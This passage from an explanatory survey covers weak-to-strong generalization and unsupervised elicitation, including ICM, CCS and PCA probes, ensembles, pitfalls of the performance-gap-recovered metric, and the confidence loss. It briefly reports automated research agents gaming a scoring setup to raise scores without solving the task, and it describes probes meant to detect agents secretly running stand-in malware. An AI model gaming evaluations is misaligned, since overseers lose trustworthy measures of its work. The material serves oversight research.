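| Sun and colleagues, solvers | 7B and 34B | Leaving out hard solutions cost 1.4 points at 7B and 3.2 at 34B with one dataset, and 0.8 at both sizes with another |
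| Sun and colleagues, graders | 7B and 34B | A 34B grader helped a 7B solver a lot; a 7B grader still helped a 34B solver |
| Kordi and colleagues | 1B to 14B | Larger models were more accurate, but transfer between distant levels was weak at every size |
| Parashar and colleagues | 1.5B and 3B, from different families | One level after another beat an equal mixture on hard Countdown problems at 1.5B (31.5% to 18.1%) and lost badly at 3B (11.2% to 47.9%) |

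## Misleading features, unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Training on easy examples makes correct labels possible, but it does not determine what the student will rely on when it reaches hard ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on data with complications that standard benchmarks leave out. They also tested ensembles, methods that use no outside labels, and combinations of these with easy labels. None of the methods worked reliably.

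### Eliciting a judgement without labels

Unsupervised elicitation means drawing out a model's own judgement on a task without labels from people or other models. If pretraining has already taught the student the task, and weak labels only indicate which task it is, a description of the task might be enough. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision.

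Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels that fit together best according to the pretrained model:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label, given all the other labelled examples. A contradiction is a pair of labels that can't both hold, such as "true" for two different answers to one mathematics problem. Without the contradiction term, the search could get a high score by labelling every example "true". The number α balances the two terms.

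Suppose the examples include "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and the reverse of each. Labeling the first two claims true and their reversals false scores well, because a model given some of the labels can predict the rest.

There are too many possible label sets to check them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
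2. Pick another example, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with a small probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Fine-tune the model on the finished labels, or use them as solved examples in its prompt.

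The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Llama 3 models fine-tuned on different labels. The models judged solutions to mathematics problems (GSM8K), judged answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and picked the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca).

| Source of labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
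| Individual human raters | – | – | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |

When used as examples in a prompt, ICM labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that random errors do little harm, but a prompt holds few examples, so random errors have less chance to average out than in fine-tuning on a large dataset.

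Wen and colleagues also built a test that ICM could not pass. They paired poems so that only one of each pair mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. The model had to judge which poem was better without being told of this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. Even a weak teacher that made many errors could have helped here, because its labels would have carried some information about the preference.

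*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also gives reasons to be cautious about the successes. On GSM8K and Alpaca, a much simpler method nearly matched correct labels, but only with small training sets. The method takes the model's first answers, removes contradictions and fine-tunes on the result. With the full sets, correct labels gave about 10 points more accuracy, while the simple methods mostly gained less or nothing, and some fell to near chance. On TruthfulQA, the check for contradictions used information from the correct labels, which may have inflated ICM's score.

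They also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had covered all 256 examples. Someone without the correct labels would not have known when to stop the search.

### The methods under test

Canavan and colleagues assumed that an overseer has hard examples without labels, easy examples with labels, and a pretrained model. They used Llama 3.1 8B for most tests and the 70B version for some. The model had to judge each claim without writing out its reasoning.

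Some of the methods used prompting. In one, the model labelled examples, then labelled again with its own earlier labels included in the prompt as solved examples, over several rounds. The researchers tested this method instead of ICM because it gives similarly accurate labels with much less compute.

The other methods used probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a text) as input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers showed the model each claim twice, followed once by a word such as "Yes" and once by "No". They subtracted each group's average activations from the activations in that group to remove the effect of the word itself, then used the difference between the two versions to score the claim.

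| Probe | Easy labels? | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | No | Finds weights that give the two versions opposite, confident predictions |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | No | Finds the direction in which the differences between versions vary most |
| Easy-to-hard | Yes | Learns from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger |
| CCS plus easy labels | Yes | Adds the CCS loss on hard examples to the ordinary training loss on easy ones |
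| Consensus ensemble | No | Combines 128 or 256 probes, reversing any that disagree with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples |
| Ensemble weighted by easy labels | Yes | Gives more weight to probes that do better on the number comparisons |

Each ensemble consisted of either random probes or the leading PCA directions. For the last method, the researchers weighted each member according to its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) on the easy set. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Each weight was proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), so a member with an AUROC of 0.9 counted about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

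The evaluation gave the unsupervised probes help that an overseer without labels could not provide. A probe trained without labels may separate true claims from false ones without indicating which group is true, so the researchers used correct labels to decide. They also used labelled results on ordinary GSM8K problems to choose which layer of the model to probe.

### Features more prominent than the truth

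The CCS loss shows why a method without labels can find the wrong feature. If p_yes and p_no are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions of a claim, the loss is:

loss = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + (the smaller of p_yes and p_no)²

A probe that tracks the truth gives a claim and its negation probabilities of 1 and 0 if the claim is true, and 0 and 1 if it is false, so its loss is zero. If each question mentions a professor's opinion, a probe that gives 1 and 0 when the professor agrees with the claim, and 0 and 1 when the professor disagrees, also has a loss of zero. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS requirement in this way, and found that unsupervised methods seem to pick up whichever feature is most prominent.

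Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods. They gave the model one correct and one incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem and had it judge which was more correct. They added a feature to one of the two solutions at random, so the feature was uncorrelated with correctness.

- **A professor's opinion.** A sentence saying that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points.
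- **Punctuation.** Extra exclamation points, question marks and full stops changed it by less than 5 points for most methods.
- **Tense.** Rewriting a solution in the past or future tense changed it by less than 2 points for most methods.

The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense. Unlike them, a professor's answer is also some evidence of the truth in ordinary text, so a model that relies on it is making a reasonable inference that fails here. The same could happen wherever a widespread human belief is wrong.

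Results were worse on existing datasets with two competing features. LIAR contains political statements whose truth is unrelated to whether they lean left or right. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes gave predictions that matched political leaning better than truth. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except repeated self-labelling gave predictions that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

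Different methods avoided the wrong feature on the two datasets, so no one could have picked a safe method in advance.

### Training data that are almost all safe

An overseer who wants to detect rare misconduct will have mostly harmless examples. This is a particular problem for CCS. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false. Subtracting each group's average to remove the effect of the word then also removes much of the information about truth.

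By the same argument, CCS and PCA should fail when every claim is incorrect. On GSM8K, they got significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct, but when all of them were incorrect they did as well as with balanced data, or better. The researchers call the second result surprising and do not explain it.

A more realistic test used Ctrl-Z, a set of command sequences from AI agents doing computer administration. Some agents did their assigned task honestly, while others tried to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. The methods had to score safe sequences above malicious ones after training on data in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe.

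With 99% or 100% safe data, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70B model exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87, meaning it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one in 87% of pairs. The balance of the data could not affect this probe because it had trained only on number comparisons. The same kind of probe reached 0.67 on the 8B model, where methods such as CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. Easy labels may therefore transfer better in a larger model, but the evidence comes from two sizes of one model family.

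Even the score of 0.87 may not measure the detection of malice alone. The researchers' filtering left at least one command written by a weaker model in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A probe could therefore gain some accuracy by picking up differences between the two models' commands.

The unsupervised methods did poorly on Ctrl-Z even with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post about the work, attributes this partly to prominent but irrelevant features such as length.

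### Questions with no correct answer

Some questions have no factual answer, and others are beyond the model's knowledge. A useful method would give these intermediate scores, so that overseers know not to rely on them. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and tested the 70B model. They measured relative confidence:

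relative confidence = ½V_math / [½V_math + ½V_politics + ¼(M_math − M_politics)²]

V is the variance of each group's scores and M is their mean. If the mathematics scores have a variance of 4, the politics scores have a variance of 1, and the means are equal, relative confidence is 2/2.5, or 80%. If the two groups have identical scores, it is 50%.

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. These methods were roughly as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic, and sometimes more confident. Repeated self-labelling eventually classified all the liberal answers as correct.

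A low value can also occur when a method separates examples by subject, as CCS did. If the method gives all political claims similar scores, far from the average for mathematics, the last term in the formula becomes large. Looking at each subject's scores separately would distinguish this failure from overconfidence.

### Why ensembles helped only partly

The researchers hoped that at least one ensemble member would track the truth even if another feature was more prominent. But all the members used the same model's activations, so a feature that is prominent in those activations can lead many members to the same wrong answer.

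As an invented example, suppose a professor is right on half of the questions. Each of 129 probes is right 90% of the time when the professor is right and 40% of the time when the professor is wrong, so each has an overall accuracy of 65%. Even if the probes' errors are otherwise independent, their majority vote is right on nearly all of the questions the professor gets right and only about 1% of the rest. The ensemble's accuracy is therefore just over 50%, well below the 65% of each probe, even though the probes usually agree.

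Weighting the members by their performance on easy examples should help if the easy examples reveal which members follow the wrong feature. Number comparisons contain no professors or political opinions, so a probe that relies on these features elsewhere may still do well on them. Adding hints to the easy examples and making half of the hints wrong might work better, but this requires knowing which feature is misleading, and the researchers assumed an overseer would not know.

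These results apply less directly to ensembles of separately trained teachers, especially from different model families, because their members do not share one set of activations. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong training method. They acknowledge that some of their datasets are artificial, particularly the mixture of mathematics and politics. They also acknowledge that other remedies might work, such as estimating rough labels with a simple prompt and using them to rebalance the training data.

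### Adding a few labels from the hard task

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, later combined ICM with a few correct labels from the task itself. They used ICM to predict the most common answers to survey questions in different countries. For the three countries where it did worst, they fixed the label at the correct answer for the question on which the model was least certain, then ran the search again. They did this once in each of four cross-validation runs, so they used four correct labels per country.

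| Country | Least certain question | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 70% | 42% |
| Britain | 76% | 61% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% |

For Nigeria, accuracy rose by more than 30 points over ICM alone. One label per run contains very little information about a whole country's opinions, so it probably helped the search choose between sets of labels that seemed similarly coherent. The experiments used a single random seed, so some of the improvement may be luck.

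The result fits the theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) that methods like ICM succeed when the pretrained model's prior is close to the process that produces the correct answers. That prior may be poor for countries that appear less often in the model's training text.

Checking the questions a model is least certain about may not help with misleading features, though. A model that follows the professor could be confident on the questions where the professor is wrong, so the method would not select them. Correct labels for a random sample of hard examples would be more likely to expose the problem.

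## Checking a gain against its cost and simpler alternatives

Chains and ensembles take more work than training on one teacher's labels, so they are worth using only if they beat simpler methods. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is not enough on its own to judge whether they do, because it depends on the weak teacher's score as well as the student's.

### When the reference point moves

With a 60% teacher, a 75% student and a 90% ceiling, PGR is 0.5. Suppose an ensemble then scores 70% and its student 78%. The new student is 3 points more accurate than the old one, but its PGR is lower, at 0.4, when measured from the ensemble, because it has recovered 8 of 20 points. Its PGR is 0.6 when measured from the original teacher, or 18 of 30 points.

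Published results show the same effect. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters (14B) on science questions from SciQ. With GPT-2 as the teacher, the student scored 77.9% and PGR was 46%. With a 1.8B Qwen teacher, the student scored 88.1% and PGR was 45%. The second student scored 10 points higher, but PGR hardly changed because its teacher scored 19 points higher than GPT-2. If PGR were measured from GPT-2's score in both cases, it would be 46% for the first student and 82% for the second.

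PGR is meaningless when the weak teacher scores above the ceiling. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), Mistral-7B taught Llama3-8B to make everyday moral judgements. The teacher scored 89.4%, while the ceiling, the student model trained on correct labels, was 86.5%. A student that scored 88% after training on the teacher's labels would be worse than its teacher, but its PGR would be 0.48, because the numerator and denominator are both negative.

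Small test sets add noise to PGR. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a teacher score of 11.4% and a ceiling of 19.6% on 500 mathematics problems, compared with 9.3% and 20.1% on 5,000. A student that scored 16% on both sets would have a PGR of 0.56 on the small set and 0.62 on the large one. On the small set, the student's score would also have a standard error of about 1.6 points, or about 0.2 in PGR.

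*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports test accuracy instead of PGR because accuracy gives a more detailed picture. Anyone who uses PGR should measure every method against the same teacher and report the accuracies of the teacher, the ceiling model, and the student before and after training. In one comparison in *Trust Functions*, the teacher scored 52.6%, the untrained student 79.4% and the ceiling model 87.0%, so the student had a PGR of 78% before any training on weak labels.

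### Three different gains

A claim that an ensemble or a chain "works" can refer to any of three comparisons:

- The student beats the combined teacher. If it does not, the teachers' answers are better than the student's, and training the student has achieved little.
- The student beats the student of the best single teacher. This is the test of whether the extra teachers or steps helped.
- The student comes close to the same model trained on correct labels, so there is little left to gain.

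Suppose a student trained by the best single teacher scores 75%. If an ensemble of teachers scores 70% and its student scores 73%, the student is more accurate than the ensemble but less accurate than the single teacher's student. If the ensemble scores 80% and its student scores 78%, training on the ensemble has improved the student, but the ensemble's own answers are more accurate.

Li and Cai also note that success in one comparison does not imply success in another, although their second comparison is with the best single teacher itself. In an extreme case from their example of two worlds that look the same, the two teachers have equal weights, so the parts of their answers that the student cannot represent cancel out. The student copies the combined teacher perfectly, and both have an error of 2.25, which gives a PGR of 0. But in the first world, the students of the individual teachers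 have errors of 4.25 and 8.25. Combining the teachers nearly halved the error compared with the better of these two students, but PGR measured from the combined teacher does not show this gain.

The result of the third comparison depends on the test data. The best method that Le and colleagues tried for reward models scored an average of 0.11 points above the ceiling on the dataset used for training. On other datasets, it scored 5.45 points below a model trained on correct labels for those datasets.

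In practice, there is a further alternative. The weak teacher usually needs some correct labels for its own training, and the strong model could train on those directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) measures this with the outperforming ratio:

outperforming ratio = excess error of the strong model trained on the few correct labels / excess error of the weak-to-strong student

Excess error is the error beyond what the best possible predictor would make. If direct training leaves an excess error of 12 points and weak-to-strong training leaves 15, the ratio of the first to the second is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means that direct training has lower error, and it uses fewer resources. This comparison matters less for research on oversight, where the weak teacher stands in for a person and the goal is to learn what happens without correct labels.

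Correct labels can also be useful after weak training. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the strong model's internal representations, and it averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks. The same kind of classifier reached 78% when they first fine-tuned the strong model on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

### Tuning on labels that would not exist

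Researchers need correct labels to score a method, but using the same labels to choose between versions makes the chosen version's score too high. Suppose someone tries 20 equally good versions whose scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring one will score about 1.9 points too high on average. If the teacher is 10 points below the ceiling, that adds 0.19 to PGR.

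Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, but held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. They also openly reported some results that depend on correct labels. On the preference data, for example, PGR reached about 30% to 40% when they combined extra training on the conversation text with stopping at the best moment.

The problem is greater when software runs the search. In Wen and colleagues' experiment with automated researchers, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which in effect made the test set a validation set. Some agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the intended problem, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. It then tested the two best methods on tasks not used in the search, allowing changes to their settings but not to the methods. The method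 with a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, avoided part of this problem by dividing each dataset into four parts: one with correct labels to train the teacher, one with weak labels to train the student, one with weak labels to decide when to stop training, and one with correct labels for the final test. Weak labels can also guide other choices, such as the number of teachers in an ensemble. If a method needs correct labels to make such a choice, a comparison should count them and give simpler methods the same number.

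### Counting the cost

The table counts what each method needs to produce one student, leaving out the models trained only for comparison. All the figures are calculated from the procedures, not measured. The last column assumes that the models in the chain have relative sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8, that every teacher in the ensemble has size 1, and that each run uses the same number of examples. It also assumes that labelling an example takes a third as much compute as training on it.

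| Method | Training runs | Labelling passes | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, one teacher | 2 | 1 | 9.3 |
| Three-step chain | 4 | 3 | 17.3 |
| Ensemble of T teachers | T + 1 | T | 14.7 for T = 5 |
| Easy labels only | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The chain takes almost twice as much compute as direct training here, but the difference shrinks when the models are further apart in size. If each model is ten times as large as the one before, the final student accounts for most of the compute. The chain then takes about 15% more compute than direct training, and an ensemble of five takes less than 1% more.

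Compute is only part of what these methods require. Bagged teachers can train at the same time, while boosted teachers and the models in a chain must train one after another. Easy labels look least demanding in the table because it leaves out the work of rating difficulty and checking the labels. Finding a good method can also take far more time and money than running it. Anthropic's automated search took 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 for one pair of small models.

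### The confidence loss

The auxiliary confidence loss needs no more training runs or labelling passes than direct training, so it is a natural method to compare with a chain or an ensemble. It replaces each weak label with a mixture of that label and the student's current answer:

training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

The weight α is usually 0.5. Suppose the teacher gives a claim a 0.3 probability of being correct and the student gives it 0.8. Plain training pulls the student towards 0.3, which would change its answer. The confidence loss rounds the student's 0.8 to 1 and averages it with the teacher's 0.3, so the target is 0.65 and the student can keep its answer.

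EleutherAI set the cutoff for rounding at the median of the student's latest 32 predictions, rather than at 50%, so that about half of them rounded up and half down. This makes it harder for the student to drift towards giving the same answer to every question.

With OpenAI's smallest teacher and largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) to nearly 80%, and the student recovered almost the whole gap on many language datasets. The student also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes and depended less on when training stopped. When the gap between teacher and student was wide, using correct labels instead of weak ones to choose when to stop added 15 percentage points of PGR to plain training but only about 5 to training with the confidence loss.

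With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain training. It helped little or did harm when the teacher and student were close in size, and it also failed on some datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

EleutherAI tested the confidence loss with a 0.5B Qwen model as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets where the scores left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21, but the evidence for an average benefit was weak, with p-values of 0.135 and 0.079 in two one-sided tests. The count of wins looks more convincing, since a fair coin would give 16 or more heads in 21 tosses only about 1% of the time. Because the tests also account for the size of each difference, their weaker result suggests that plain training did better by relatively large margins on the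 other five datasets.

None of EleutherAI's other changes helped consistently. These included having the student relabel its own training data twice, training only on examples where the student was unsure, and removing the 10% of labels that disagreed most with a simple classifier on the student's representations. The researchers suggest that plain training may already bring out nearly everything a model of this size knows about these tasks. They also note that their pair of models falls in the range where OpenAI's confidence loss had little effect, so larger students might benefit more.

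Cui and colleagues' results show why an ensemble needs to be compared with simpler alternatives. On SciQ, one teacher with the confidence loss produced a better student than five averaged teachers without it. When every method used the loss, averaging five teachers added only about one point over the best single teacher, and so did using FlyingSquid, a label model. The student trained with FlyingSquid scored 85.5%.

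### Using the student's own answers selectively

Lang and colleagues use the student's answer only when it probably knows the right one. Their method has four steps:

1. The strong model answers questions from a different dataset with correct labels, and the researchers record which answers are right.
2. The strong model learns to predict from a question whether it will answer correctly.
3. On the new task, the method keeps the strong model's answer if this prediction is above 80%. Otherwise it uses the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.
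4. The student trains on the resulting mixture.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the 14B student. BoolQ, like CosmosQA, tests reading comprehension.

| Dataset and teacher | Teacher | Plain | Confidence loss | Selective | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| SciQ, Qwen 1.8B | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
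| BoolQ, Qwen 1.8B | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA, GPT-2 | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| CosmosQA, Qwen 1.8B | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

The selective method was the most accurate in all six tests, but its lead over the best of six other methods ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as the teacher, the student trained with the confidence loss was less accurate than its teacher, with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of −11%. The gap between teacher and ceiling was 25 points, so the confidence loss can also fail when the gap is wide.

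Some of the improvement may come from the extra correct labels. In one test with the 1.8B teacher, the student learned to predict its own success but still trained on the ordinary weak labels. Compared with plain training, this alone raised accuracy by 1.9 points on SciQ, 1.7 on BoolQ and 0.9 on CosmosQA, while the full method added about 2.5 on each.

The predictions of success also have to transfer to the new task. Predictions learned from ARC's school science questions separated questions the model could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 89% on SciQ and about 80% on the two reading tasks. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, the AUROC was 48%, no better than guessing. The method is therefore least dependable on a new kind of hard task, where weak labels are also likely to be poor.

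### Filtering with trust functions

*Trust Functions* addresses the same problem by filtering the weak teacher's answers. A small neural network estimates the probability that an answer is correct from the teacher's internal state at the end of that answer. The network learns from questions with correct labels, then scores the teacher's answers to new questions. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

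The table compares students trained on equal numbers of examples. The teachers had between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the general-knowledge figures are averages over five benchmarks. "Agreement" means keeping only the labels on which two weak teachers agree.

| Task and student | Untrained | Plain | Agreement | Trust filter | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
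| General knowledge, Qwen3 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.1 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| AIME mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | – | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2 13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | – | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3 14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | – | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The filter beat plain training in every row, though by only 0.6 points on AIME. It also beat agreement between two teachers, which did worse than plain training for the 14B Qwen student. The paper reports "recovery" measured from the untrained student, so its percentages are not comparable with PGR.

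In the chess experiments, filtering the labels helped more than adding a chain. Without filtering, a chain from the 0.6B teacher to the 14B student raised accuracy from 38.1% to 39.1%. Filtering the labels in a single step, without a chain, raised it to 44.1%, 5 points above the unfiltered chain. Filtering at every step of the chain raised it to 48.2%, so the chain added about 4 points once the labels were filtered. This fits the idea that an unfiltered chain loses much of its advantage by passing mistakes on to larger models.

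Filtered weak labels beat correct ones mostly because of which puzzles the filter selected. When the researchers kept those puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the correct ones, the 14B student scored 43.6%, close to the 44.1% it reached with the teacher's moves. The selected puzzles were easier, but that alone does not explain the result, since a random selection with the same difficulty ratings gave only 35.9%. A "ceiling" trained on randomly chosen examples is therefore not an upper limit, and a PGR near or above 1 may mean that the method chose better examples.

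The filter adds little compute, because the teacher has to process the new questions anyway and the extra network is small. The main requirement is correctly labelled data to train the filter. These data came from other datasets with the same format for general knowledge and mathematics, but from the same collection of puzzles for chess. For chess, a user would therefore need to check whether training the student directly on these data works just as well. The filter transferred poorly when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

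A small labelled sample from the new task can help decide how many labels to keep. For a given cutoff, the researchers calculate an upper limit on the share of wrong labels:

upper limit = share wrong in the sample + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of sampled labels above the cutoff, and δ is the accepted chance that the true share of wrong labels exceeds the upper limit. If 3% of 500 such labels are wrong and δ is 5%, the upper limit is about 8.5%. In the paper's test, a 10% limit left 16% of the labels. The guarantee applies to a cutoff chosen in advance, so trying many cutoffs on the same sample weakens it.

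### Two limits of using small models as teachers

All these results use a small model in place of a human overseer, which could make them look too promising. Pretraining text already contains human answers to the tested tasks, and future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's students imitate a small model's errors.

Burns and colleagues expect the human answers in pretraining text to inflate results for prompting more than for fine-tuning, because prompting may work best on tasks the model has effectively seen before. These answers could also inflate results for easy labels, the confidence loss and selective training, which all rely on the student already knowing a lot about the hard task.

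If future models imitate human errors easily, several of the remedies could weaken together. Combining the judgements of several people removes individual slips but leaves the misconceptions they share. A chain could pass those misconceptions to every later model. If the student has already adopted the human answer, the confidence loss would make it more confident in that answer.

There would also be no ceiling model for tasks that people cannot judge, so nobody could calculate PGR. EleutherAI argues that overseers would still need some signal more reliable than ordinary human labels to confirm that a student had generalized as intended. Burns and colleagues suggest that researchers could already have people who know much less than today's strongest models, such as third-grade children, supervise those models and check whether the results resemble those with small models as teachers.
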